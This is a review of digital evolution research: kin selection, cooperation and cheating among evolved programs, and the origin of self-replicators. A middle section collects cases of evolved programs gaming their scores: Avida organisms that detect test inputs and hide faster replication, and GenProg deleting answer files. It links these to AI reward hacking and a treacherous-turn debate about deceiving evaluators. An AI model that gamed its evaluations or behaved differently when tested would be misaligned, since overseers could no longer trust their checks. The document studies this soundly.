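In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping others will spread, even though helpers have fewer offspring as a result. It spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses and *b* is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's gene. If the helper loses one offspring and the recipient gains three, the gene spreads when *r* is 0.5, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1, but not when *r* is 0.25.

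Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule in simulated robots that collected food and could share it with their group. Each population had 200 groups of eight robots, and each robot had 33 genes with random starting values. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran 20 populations for each combination. An outside program copied genomes in proportion to the robots' fitness. After 500 generations, how much the robots shared depended on both relatedness and the ratio of cost to benefit, in line with the rule.

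Researchers still dispute Hamilton's wider theory, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as part of its "inclusive fitness". Some recent papers propose replacing inclusive fitness with a different measure, but *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) argues that they misunderstand it. The dispute matters less for digital experiments because researchers can count directly how many carriers of a gene benefit from an act.

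Unrelated organisms can also gain by helping those that help them in return. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports that such reciprocity never arose by itself in simulated robots, and that most robots in the ten evolved populations did not cooperate. When the experimenters added about one reciprocating robot per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs and the robots helped each other fairly often. Reciprocity could therefore succeed in this system, but mutation did not produce it. Cooperation may fail to evolve because no easy series of mutations leads to it, as happened with EQU when simpler functions were not rewarded.

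### How precisely altruists choose whom to help

In a population that reproduces asexually, a mutant that has lost a gene for altruism is still a close relative of the altruists around it. An altruist that helps all its kin will therefore also help some of these cheaters. Hamilton's theory predicts that selection will favour altruists that direct their help more accurately to carriers of the same gene.

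In 2011 Jeff Clune, Heather Goldsby, Charles Ofria and Robert Pennock tested this prediction in Avida by making altruists with different targeting rules compete, and the most accurate rule available always won. One rule directed help to kin, and a stricter one directed it to organisms more genetically similar to the altruist than kin would normally be. A third, which biologists call a "green beard" rule, used perfect knowledge of which organisms carried the altruism gene. The name comes from an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one.

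According to MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic*, populations that had been helping kin switched to helping genetically similar organisms once they could sense that similarity. This would be hard to test in living organisms, because a biologist can't easily give a population of altruists a new sense. But because the experimenters supplied the senses and the rules, the result shows which rule selection favours when several are available, not how organisms would evolve the ability to recognise a gene in others.

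### Death that benefits relatives

Some *E. coli* bacteria burst and release a toxin that kills nearby bacteria lacking a resistance gene. Goings, Clune and colleagues modelled this behaviour in Avida in 2004. Their paper, *Kin-Selection: The Rise and Fall of Kin-Cheaters*, is about organisms that exploit help meant for relatives.

Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, asked whether benefits to relatives alone can make single-celled organisms evolve programmed death, in which a cell destroys itself. Other biologists had suggested alternative explanations, such as that the behaviour is a side effect of a useful gene or a leftover from an earlier environment. To exclude these, Vostinar and colleagues rewarded no logic operations, so an organism could gain extra processor time only through another's death. They also fixed every genome at 100 instructions.

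Mutation could add a death instruction, which killed the organism in 5 percent of attempts. In one version of the experiment, a death made the offspring of kin within two cells run five times as fast. In the other, it slowed the offspring of non-kin within two cells to a fifth of the normal speed. At most 24 organisms could be within that range. In the controls, a death had no effect on other organisms. Each treatment had 30 populations, which evolved for about 2,000 generations.

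The software counted a neighbour as kin if its genome differed from the dying organism's by at most a set number of instructions. The table gives the percentage of organisms that executed the death instruction at three of these thresholds.

| Differences allowed between kin | Death helps kin | Death harms non-kin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.09% |

Only 0.09 percent of organisms in the controls executed the instruction, so benefits to kin were enough to make the behaviour spread. Vostinar and colleagues also report 12.5 percent for deaths that helped kin at a threshold of three, apparently for the same treatment. Both figures are more than 100 times the control rate.

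At a threshold of 100, every organism counts as kin. A death that harms only non-kin therefore harms nobody, making the treatment equivalent to the control. A death that helps kin helps every organism nearby, including cheaters that do not carry the death instruction. At update 2,000, the average death reached about 18 of these cheaters, compared with about five at a threshold of three. A threshold of zero excluded more cheaters but also many carriers with harmless mutations. Early in the runs, each death reached only about seven kin at a threshold of zero, compared with nearly 20 at a threshold of three.

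In Avida, offspring are born next to their parents, so an organism's neighbours are often close relatives, even if organisms can't recognise kin. This alone did not make programmed death evolve, probably because neighbours also compete for the same cells, so helping some relatives partly harms others.

Vostinar and colleagues conclude that helping kin favours programmed death more strongly than harming non-kin does. This was true at a threshold of three, but the two versions were almost equal at zero. At three, few neighbours were different enough to be harmed, so each death in the harming version affected only 0.27 targets on average early in the runs. The gap may therefore reflect how many organisms each death reached rather than a general advantage of helping over harming.

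The experimenters supplied the death instruction, its large effects and perfect kin recognition, and evolution determined only how many organisms used the instruction. The experiment is good evidence that kin selection can spread such a behaviour, but it does not show how a cell would first acquire the machinery to kill itself.

### Groups that divide up tasks

Cooperation can also involve specialisation. In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) studied groups of digital organisms that were penalised for changing tasks. Goldsby (2011) traces the idea to the economist Adam Smith, who proposed that people divide work partly to avoid losing time between tasks. In her experiments, groups divided their work more when switching was penalised, which supported Smith's proposal.

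The organisms coordinated their roles in several ways, including exchanging messages, arranging themselves in spatial patterns and splitting tasks into stages. In the summary accompanying their data, the researchers report that under high switching costs, individuals often lost the ability to perform tasks alone and needed other members of their group. They regard this loss of independence as part of how a group becomes an individual. A simple explanation is that once an organism always has partners, a mutation that prevents it from working alone does not reduce its fitness, so selection no longer preserves the ability.

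### Cells that take on damaging work

In most animals, only germ cells can found a new organism, and the rest of the body is made up of somatic cells. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) tested one explanation for this division of labor in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*. Metabolism can damage DNA, so a body may do better if some cells do the damaging work while others keep an intact copy of the genome.

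The experiment's world held 400 "multicells", each of which began as one self-copying cell and could grow to 25. The cells earned resources by computing Avida's nine logic functions. Once a multicell had 500 units of resource, the software chose one of its eligible cells at random, possibly mutated it, and used it to found a new multicell that replaced another. A cell could execute an instruction that permanently excluded it and its descendants from this choice.

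Computing NOT was harmless, but each time a cell performed any other function, every instruction in its genome had a fixed probability of mutating. The researchers ran 30 populations at each of several probabilities between 0 and 7.5 percent. At 0.075 percent, 72 percent of cells excluded themselves from reproduction, and these cells did 99 percent of the damaging work. The average excluded cell performed 64 damaging functions, enough to change about 5 percent of its instructions, while the average eligible cell performed 0.6.

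Few cells excluded themselves when the functions did no damage, because there was little reason to protect the genome. Such cells were also rare at the highest probability of damage, where a single function changed 7.5 percent of a cell's instructions on average and multicells never took the first steps towards dividing the work.

The lineages show how the division arose. According to *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?* (Chase, 2014), all the cells were at first germ cells that did no damaging work. They then began to do such work, which became concentrated in some of them. These hard-working cells stopped being germ cells only later. To test whether the intermediate stage mattered, Goldsby and colleagues ran a control in which the software spread the damage evenly among eligible cells. Only 6 percent of cells then excluded themselves from the germ line, compared with 72 percent before.

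The researchers had supplied instructions for sending messages and sensing position, but the cells had to evolve ways of using them. Disabling the instruction for receiving messages slowed the multicells' resource gathering in 29 of the 30 populations, and disabling the position sensor slowed it in 12.

A cell can cheat in this arrangement by doing damaging work without excluding itself, so that it may still be chosen to found a new multicell. To test whether such cheaters could take over, Goldsby and colleagues removed the self-exclusion instruction from some cells in evolved populations. The cheaters increased at first and then died out, because multicells founded by cheaters passed more damage to their offspring.

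The life cycle the researchers supplied probably made this outcome much more likely. Every multicell begins as a single cell, so a cheater chosen as founder produces a multicell of its own descendants and no longer benefits from honest partners. If groups had formed from mixtures of unrelated cells, cheaters could have kept exploiting others.

The division of labor also depended on scarcity. When the researchers provided an unlimited reward for the harmless function NOT, multicells evolved neither damaging work nor somatic cells. Where damaging functions were worth performing, somatic cells gave access to otherwise unusable resources. In an environment where some functions did much more damage than others, 24 of 30 populations that could evolve somatic cells came to perform the most damaging function, compared with 3 of 30 that could not evolve them.

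This experiment had group reproduction built in. Moreno and Ofria use their DISHTINY system to study how groups become reproducing units in the first place. Their paper *Toward Open-Ended Fraternal Transitions in Individuality* uses "fraternal" to refer to groups formed by relatives.

### Random programs that evolve not to steal

The populations in *Tapes Together Strong* start as 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each, written in a modified machine code for the Z80, an early microprocessor. Self-copying programs arise from this random code without being supplied, and the experiment has no separate mechanism for group reproduction. It tests whether the self-copying programs will also steal energy from each other.

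In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy, can store up to 255, and is paired with another program. The two programs form a 64-byte loop of memory in which each can read and overwrite the other. Every instruction uses one unit of energy. The chance that a program executes the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so the program with more energy usually runs faster. At the end of the round, the software cuts the loop back into two programs. The software has no command for reproduction, so a program has to reproduce by writing its own code over its partner's.

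The researchers also added an instruction, STEAL, which takes energy from the partner but gives the thief only 80 percent of it. Suppose copying uses 11 units of energy, as it does for an efficient handwritten program, and a thief takes 16 units once per round.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | gains 13 | loses 3 |
| Program steals | gains 25.8 | gains 9.8 |

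A program gets more energy by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal end up with less than two that don't. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In standard models with random partners and no memory of past encounters, defection (here, stealing) wins.

In the experiment, stealing remained rare even when the software paired programs at random. This held for every amount of theft in the main runs, and when programs could set the amount themselves. The runs lasted 6 million rounds, with ten random seeds per setting.

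The paper classes programs as cooperative if they do not steal, but these programs still reproduce by destroying their partner's code. They cooperate only in the narrow sense that they do not waste energy.

### Why stealing stayed rare

One explanation in *Tapes Together Strong* is starvation. Two programs without savings have 48 units of energy between them. If a thief steals *δ* units with each of the 11 writes it needs for a copy, each write removes 1 + 0.2*δ* units from the pair. The energy runs out before the copy is complete if 11 × (1 + 0.2*δ*) exceeds 48, or when *δ* is above about 17.

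To test this without mutation, the researchers put working replicators and the STEAL instruction into random populations, each at a frequency of 1 percent. Thieves remained below 20 percent, and they did much worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16. Both results fit the calculation.

A broader test fits the starvation explanation less well. The researchers made STEAL easier to evolve and harder for mutation to destroy, then tried 24 combinations of theft size and efficiency, the share of the stolen amount that a thief keeps. By the same formula, thieves should starve above about 4.5 units per write at 25 percent efficiency, but only above about 67 at 95 percent. Yet the average share of thieves was about 21 percent at the lower efficiency and 20 percent at the higher one. It was also about the same for thefts of 16 and 64 units. Starvation can stop some thieves, but it does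 not seem to be the main reason that most programs did not steal.

The researchers think the ability to evolve methods of copying also matters. In one recorded encounter, a program with 200 units met a thief with 157. The thief stole from the program until it had more units than its victim, but the victim overwrote part of the stealing code, made the thief halt, and copied itself over the thief. One encounter does not show how often programs defeat thieves this way.

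They also built a simpler model, in which 1,000 agents either cooperate or defect and the agent with more energy in a pair is more likely to replace the other with a copy of itself. Defectors take over when the agents' energy is compared after they interact, even though pairs of defectors lose energy, and cooperators take over when it is compared before. When agents inherit the timing of this comparison along with their strategy, cooperators take over wherever mutual defection reduces energy or leaves it unchanged, and keep a substantial share of the population where mutual defection increases it.

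Hamilton's rule suggests a further reason for the result, which makes it less surprising. In the paper's mathematical account, a new copy keeps whatever energy remains in the half of memory it occupies. A program that steals energy from its partner and then overwrites the partner with a copy of itself has therefore taken that energy from its own offspring and wasted a fifth of it. In the simpler model, agents that copy themselves before they interact are already paired with their own copies, so relatedness is as high as it can be. The software pairs programs at random, but a program that reproduces during the encounter replaces its partner with a relative. The experiment is thus better evidence for restraint between a program and its copies than for cooperation between unrelated programs.

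### Where cooperation failed

The benefit of meeting only neighbours depended on how energy was distributed. When some locations supplied much more energy than others, well-mixed populations remained simple replicators with little energy. Populations in which programs met only their four nearest neighbours evolved more complex programs and kept much more energy. Efficient replicators first appeared in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones. When energy was uniform, stealing stayed rare with either kind of pairing, although programs that met only their neighbours still evolved more complex code.

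The researchers also gave programs a choice between two arithmetic tasks. The solo task was to add a fixed number to the program's own input, while the joint task was to add the inputs of both programs. The rewards formed another prisoner's dilemma. Each program earned 6 shares if both solved the joint task and 5 if both solved the solo task, but if one solved the solo task and the other the joint task, the solo solver earned 7 and its partner earned 2. Programs received free energy only when their reserves were low, for example below a quarter of capacity.

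The populations mostly abandoned the solo task and solved the joint one, and did so more often when programs met only their neighbours. Stealing rose briefly and then declined. Joint solutions became less common as free energy grew more plentiful. When programs could no longer read their partner's input directly and had to evolve a way to communicate it, joint solutions fell sharply and solo solutions increased.

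In a further test, programs could also give energy away, and only those with fewer than 128 units received free energy. The richer program always ran first. In one version of the energy accounting, with each theft fixed at 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population. The free-energy rule probably contributed, because a program that lost energy to a thief could fall below the limit and qualify for more. In that case, stealing increased the population's total energy instead of reducing it. When programs ran in random order, stealing did not spread in this way.

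## Case reports of unexpected strategies and exploited flaws

When programs in digital evolution experiments exploit a bug or reach a high score in an unintended way, researchers usually fix the setup, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues collected such episodes by writing to the field's mailing lists, and they made the people behind each chosen story co-authors. The accounts are therefore first-hand, and they include failed attempts that ordinary papers leave out.

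### Ofria's test environment

While researching high mutation rates in Avida, Charles Ofria tried to stop replication rates from rising so that he could study robustness separately from the speed organisms gain by performing rewarded tasks. This research led to *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues, 2001), the study of survival of the flattest.

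After each mutation, the software paused the run and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and left the others in the population.

Ofria's software tested organisms in a separate environment and removed those that replicated faster than before. Replication rates were constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave organisms the same input numbers, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they read those numbers. The test therefore showed no improvement, and the software kept them. In the main environment, where the numbers varied, they replicated faster than before.

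An earlier account in Discover (2005), which quotes Ofria, differs in one detail. It reports that the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, not that they stopped replicating. Either response would let an organism pass the test, because one that performs no tasks earns no extra processor time and shows no gain in speed. The two responses would need different code, but neither account includes any.

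Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50 percent chance of not performing it during the test. If it survives, it can perform the task later and replicate faster.

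The test could halve such a mutant's chance of entering the population, but the later advantage compounds over generations. If a surviving mutant and its descendants replicate on average 1.5 times as fast as their competitors, with the behaviour inherited unchanged and no further tests, their numbers relative to those competitors would grow about 58-fold in ten generations.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. The software removed, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This probably worked because he was measuring the replication he wanted to limit, instead of predicting it from a separate test.

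Covert's experiments on harmful mutations also ran each mutant on a separate processor first, but they removed mutants that selection would mostly have eliminated anyway. A harmful mutation that went undetected gave its carrier no advantage. Ofria removed the mutants that selection favoured most, so evading his test brought a large benefit.

### High scores without the intended behaviour

The GenProg system repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. The user writes a set of tests, and variants that pass more of them leave more offspring. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Lab tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order.

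In another GenProg experiment, programs scored higher the closer their output was to correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files, which caused the scoring code to give every candidate a perfect score. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

The right way to measure a behaviour is not always obvious. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, to jump as high as possible. He first measured the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then measured how far the block that started nearest the ground rose above it. Creatures now evolved with a few large blocks on top of a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Some scored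 nearly ten times as high as before without jumping.

### Errors in simulated physics

Karl Sims, who pioneered the evolution of such block creatures, had trouble with his simulator when he bred them to swim. The simulator used the Euler method, which calculates motion in short time steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. This is accurate enough for slow movements but not for fast ones. Each step of *h* seconds multiplies the energy of a frictionless spring that oscillates *f* times a second by 1 + (2π*fh*)². With steps of a thousandth of a second, the energy of a spring that oscillates once a second grows by about 4 percent each second. At ten oscillations a second, the energy grows about fiftyfold each second.

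Some of Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. This caused errors in the simulation to accumulate, which supplied energy that drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

In Nick Cheney's experiments with soft robots, the simulator saved computing time by using longer, less accurate time steps for robots made of fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and during a long step their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the software detected a collision. The software then pushed them out, and repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

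Correcting one error in a model may only expose another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists' energy model gave an excellent score to an arrangement with all the atoms at a single point. After they changed the model to rule this out, the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### Surprises that exploit no flaw

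Some unexpected solutions are simply good ones. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for real robots with two wheels and two light sensors. In a well-known design, each sensor connects to the wheel on the opposite side, which steers the robot towards a light. Watson and Ficici let evolution set the connection strengths to see whether this design would appear. Many robots instead reached the light by spinning along a looping path, and some backed into it.

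The researchers found that spinning, though it looks inefficient, still worked at high motor speeds, when the standard design could not correct its course quickly enough. It also worked better across differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners. A very large share of the possible connection strengths produced spinning, while the standard design needed its connection strengths to be delicately balanced.

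Other cases are harder to classify as solutions or exploits. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best ones to take one step too many. In one run, an organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. A fixed count works only on a trail of the right length, which makes it an exploit only if the researchers wanted organisms that could follow other trails too.

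### Why selection reaches these solutions

These results can arise by ordinary mutation and selection. Variants that score better on the measured outcome leave more offspring, whatever the experimenter intended. The score depends on the whole environment, including bugs and accidental patterns in the data. In an experiment on learning, Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues rewarded neural networks for eating food and avoiding poison, but happened to present the two in strict alternation. Networks evolved that ignored which object was in front of them and alternated between eating and not eating. Randomising the order fixed the problem.

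Exploits are also often easier to reach than the intended behaviour. Suppose one mutant in a thousand has a crude exploit and one in a million has the intended behaviour. A population with 1,000 mutants per generation would produce the exploit in about one generation on average and the intended behaviour in about 1,000. By then the exploit may have spread through the population, and the intended behaviour can replace it only by scoring higher.

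These exploits require no foresight or intention. The variant that deleted GenProg's answer files and the Avida organism that got through Ofria's test did not need any representation of the score or the test. Each only had to arise by mutation and then leave more offspring. Exploits can also evolve without an explicit score. A Tierra organism doubled its processor time by claiming memory it did not use. Lehman and colleagues relate the misjudged scores in their collection to reward hacking, in which an AI system gains reward without doing what its designers wanted.

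### How much the reports can show

The collection is good evidence that such outcomes occur in many different systems and in the work of experienced researchers. It can't show how often they occur, because researchers volunteered the stories and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of examples that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, but a large field in which surprises are rare could produce a similar collection. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would be a better way to find out.

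The published literature has the opposite bias, because it leaves out most exploits that researchers found and fixed. Surprise also depends on what the experimenter expected. Lehman and colleagues warn that readers who know the explanation for a result tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) systematically re-examined the repairs reported for GenProg and two similar automated program repair systems. Because of errors in the original evaluations, most of the repairs had been accepted even though they did not produce correct outputs for the test inputs. The overwhelming majority of the accepted repairs were incorrect and were equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality. The empty list was therefore an extreme example of a common result in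 these systems.

Evolutionary repair can still be useful. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who include developers of GenProg, describe the system as important mainly as an existence proof that a computer could generate useful repairs for non-trivial bugs. Neither an existence proof nor a collection of failures shows how often such repairs succeed.

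### Did the Avida organisms deceive the test?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2014 that a sufficiently intelligent AI with harmful goals might behave well during testing because it realised that this would get it released, and reveal those goals only when people could no longer stop it. He called this a treacherous turn. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, argues that one had already happened in Ofria's experiment. He uses the term for any system that learns to detect when it is being tested, hides its undesired properties during the test and shows them at other times. His definition, unlike Bostrom's, does not require the system to understand its situation.

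In the comments on Xu's *[Linkpost] Treacherous turns in the wild* (2021), which shared the post on the forum LessWrong, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected to the term "treacherous turn". He considered the case a simple example of a "nearest unblocked strategy", in which a similar route to an outcome replaces one that has been blocked. He thought a treacherous turn implied planning and some model of human beings, which the organisms lacked. He also doubted that a real one would give this kind of warning. Neel Nanda disagreed on the last point and thought toy results like this were exactly the warnings to expect.

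The details of the case support Hatfield-Dodds's view that the organisms had no plan. A system that planned to pass tests might recognise an unfamiliar kind of test, but the Avida organisms responded to particular numbers, and a different response had to evolve when Ofria changed the inputs. Conditional pauses are also not unusual in Avida. Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria (2007) found that organisms could evolve to sleep as a resource ran low, even though they missed opportunities while asleep.

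Muehlhauser is still right about the danger of relying on such a test. The organisms passed Ofria's test and then did what he had designed it to prevent. The difference between an evolved response and a plan matters more for whether the tester gets a warning. An evolved response spreads through trial and error, so a tester who keeps records may see many failed variants before one succeeds, whereas a system that plans could succeed at its first attempt.

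*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes a simple model of how selection could favour deception. Each program has a level of capability and a strategy for deceiving its evaluators. It passes the two on independently, and its fitness is the sum of their contributions. If deception adds to fitness, selection drives the population towards both greater capability and greater deception. The model assumes this benefit, so it can't show how often deception increases fitness in practice.

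The paper suggests that criteria independent of human judgement could remove selection for deceiving human evaluators but would not eliminate reward hacking. Ofria's experiment supports the second claim. His automatic test compared only replication rates, yet organisms evolved that passed it and still replicated faster in the main environment.

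## Experiments that begin with random code

Tierra and most Avida experiments start from a program that a person wrote to copy itself. These experiments show what selection does once replication exists, but not whether someone has to write the first replicator. Barricelli began with random numbers in 1953, but copying was built into the rules of his simulation. Later researchers filled memory with random instructions to see whether any program would copy itself.

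### Pargellis's Amoeba

In the mid-1990s Andrew Pargellis, a scientist at Bell Laboratories, built Amoeba, a system inspired by Tierra. Its programs were written in a language of 16 operations (Braunberg 1996, *Digital Organisms Emerge From Random Code Soup*). Each run began with 40 random programs of 1 to 25 operations, and about one random program in 10,000 could replicate. If none reproduced within a set time, the software added another 40. At that rate, it would take about 250 batches on average to get the first replicator.

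The shortest program that could replicate without help had five operations. The chance of randomly generating a particular sequence of five is 1 in 16^5, or about one in a million. The actual odds of getting a replicator were much better, presumably because many sequences work and a longer program can contain one at several positions.

Pargellis's design also made self-replicating programs more likely to arise from random code. He kept the set of operations small and the programs short, and he made single operations carry out several steps. The copy command, for instance, copied one operation into the offspring's memory and advanced a counter, so the next copy command copied the next operation.

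As the replicators evolved, they first lost useless code and later gained extra copy commands, which made them faster. Parasites of only two or three operations also appeared, so parasites can arise without a handwritten ancestor like Ray's. The software kept adding random programs, but as the existing replicators improved, these became less likely to establish themselves. A population may therefore descend from an early replicator even if new ones keep arising.

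Pargellis later expanded the language to 32 operations, chosen so that a random program would need nine essential ones to replicate. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports the formation of colonies whose members had only seven. Members shared instruction pointers, which mark the next operation to run, with their neighbours, so they did not need code to keep their own. The expected minimum of nine applied only to programs that replicated alone. A particular sequence of seven operations is 32², or 1,024, times as likely to arise by chance as a particular sequence of nine.

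### Every short genome in Avida

C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, measured the odds that a random genome could replicate in Avida by testing every possible genome of eight instructions. Each position can hold any of 26 instructions, so there are 26^8, or about 209 billion, such genomes. Of these, 914 could replicate, or about one in 228 million. No genome of seven instructions could replicate, and earlier searches had found no replicators with five or six.

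The researchers express this rarity as the number of instructions that would have to be right by chance. If a replicator needs *k* particular instructions in particular places, a random genome has them with probability 26^−*k*, so each additional required instruction makes a replicator 26 times less likely. Solving 26^−*k* = 914/26^8 gives *k* ≈ 5.9, which is less than eight because some parts of the genome can vary. Three of the fittest replicators, for example, differ only in whether the instruction that allocates memory comes before, between or after two copy instructions.

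The chance of finding a replicator depends on how much of the genome has to be right, so total length can be misleading. In *From Entropy to Information* (2015), Adami and LaBar tested a billion random genomes of 15 instructions and found 58 replicators, about 13 times the density found among genomes of eight instructions. If only one 15-instruction genome could replicate, a search at a billion genomes per second would take about 50,000 years to find it.

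The odds also depend on how common each instruction is. If six instructions are each twice as common as in a uniform mixture, a given sequence of them becomes 2^6, or 64, times as likely. Adami (2014), in *Information-theoretic considerations concerning the origin of life*, calculated that instruction frequencies close to those in existing replicators can improve the odds by many orders of magnitude. Such a bias can develop before any replicator exists. Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, found that in a later version of Amoeba, instruction frequencies first became uneven, then short pieces of code spread through memory, and finally some of these pieces combined into replicators.

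C G and colleagues also asked whether it matters which replicator comes first. The 914 replicators fall into two types that use different jump instructions, and no single mutation turns one type into the other. When each replicator evolved separately in ten populations, one type grew longer genomes and acquired rewarded logic functions, while the other rarely or never acquired any. The researchers then put ten copies of each of the 914 replicators into one population and repeated this 200 times. In 131 of the populations, the most common final genotype descended from one of the same three replicators. Later evolution may therefore depend heavily on which type comes first if replicators arise rarely, but competition makes the outcome more predictable if they arise often.

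*Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) studied 170 replicators found among three billion random Avida genomes of three lengths. Most could evolve, but some could not adapt at all.

### The BFF soup

Amoeba and Avida have commands for allocating memory to an offspring and starting it as a new program. The software in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) has no such commands. It never creates or deletes a program, so programs can reproduce only by overwriting each other, as in *Tapes Together Strong*.

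Their language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. A BFF program can move two heads like Avida's, add or subtract one from the byte under a head, copy a byte from one head to the other, and run loops. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a program of 64 random bytes contains 2.5 instructions on average.

The soup holds 131,072 such programs. In each round, or epoch, the software pairs programs at random and joins each pair into one 128-byte program. It runs this program from the first byte for a limited number of steps, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. The joined program can rewrite any of its bytes, including the code it is running. Random mutation also changes some bytes, and no program receives a score.

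To detect a takeover by replicators, the researchers devised a measure called high-order entropy. It is the information per byte calculated from the frequencies of the byte values alone, minus the information per byte that remains after compressing the whole soup. In a random soup both numbers are about 8 bits, so the difference is near zero. If every program is a copy of one program with 64 different bytes, the byte frequencies give 6 bits per byte, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the difference is near 6. In a soup containing only zeros, both numbers are near zero, so the difference is too.

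Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 1,000 soups under each of several conditions.

| Starting soup | Epochs | Share of soups that replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, without mutation and with a fixed series of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random, with a short run | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one handwritten replicator | 128 | 22% |

The short runs test whether the random starting programs already included replicators. The handwritten replicator took over only 22 percent of soups, partly because a replicator that lands in the second half of a pair may be overwritten before its code runs. If replicators present at the start spread as well as the handwritten one, about 14 soups in 1,000 would have started with one. Replicators eventually took over 400 in 1,000, so most of the successful ones must have formed during the run.

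In one run, the researchers labeled every byte with its origin and traced the first replicator to a single program at epoch 2,355. Zeros then spread through the soup before a new family of replicators took over.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other, and that random starting code and mutation play a smaller part. The control without mutation shows that these interactions are enough to produce replicators, but the researchers did not compare them with an equally long random search, so it is unclear whether the interactions are an especially good way to find replicators.

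### A simpler explanation of the soup

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *BFF*. Versari and a co-author, Agüera y Arcas, had also worked on the original study. The team points out that the earlier method could detect replicators only after they had spread through a soup, so it could not distinguish a replicator's first appearance from its takeover.

Their new detector tests individual programs by running each one next to random bytes, then running the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and so on for five generations. It repeats this process several times and counts how many of the program's 64 bytes reliably survive. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 do, a threshold that allows for unused bytes that do not get copied.

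They then counted how many programs they had to test to find one replicator, first in the soup and then among independent random programs. Most of these tests used a variant of BFF with only one copy instruction, but other variants gave very similar results.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
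| Random bytes, with the frequencies the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two heads exactly one program length apart, so a copied byte lands in the same position in the partner program.

The soup was about six times as fast as uniform random sampling, but random sampling with the soup's own byte frequencies was about three times as fast as the soup. This suggests that much of the soup's advantage comes from making useful bytes more common, which fits Adami's calculation and the results from Amoeba.

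Generating every program from scratch changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried gradual mutation. In the soup, each interaction changed about 1 to 2 percent of bytes before replicators took over. When they mutated 1 percent of bytes at each step, they had to test 440 million programs with uniform frequencies, 19 million with the soup's frequencies, 4.1 million with half instructions, and about a million with the value 64 added.

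Knierim and colleagues conclude that random mutation with suitable byte frequencies is at least as good as interaction at finding replicators. Their results support this, but at a similar rate of change, only the frequencies that the researchers designed, knowing which bytes were instructions, outperformed the soup. Any useful mixture in the soup had to arise without that knowledge. Interaction is still a weaker search method than the first study suggested, since two simple adjustments to random mutation were enough to beat it.

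They also tested whether replicators have to be built up from smaller pieces of code. They cancelled interactions that joined too many pieces, or pieces that had already been through too many combinations. Replicators still appeared, somewhat later, but could no longer take over the soup. Even when the software blocked all copying, so that programs could change a byte only by adding or subtracting one, 40 percent of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs.

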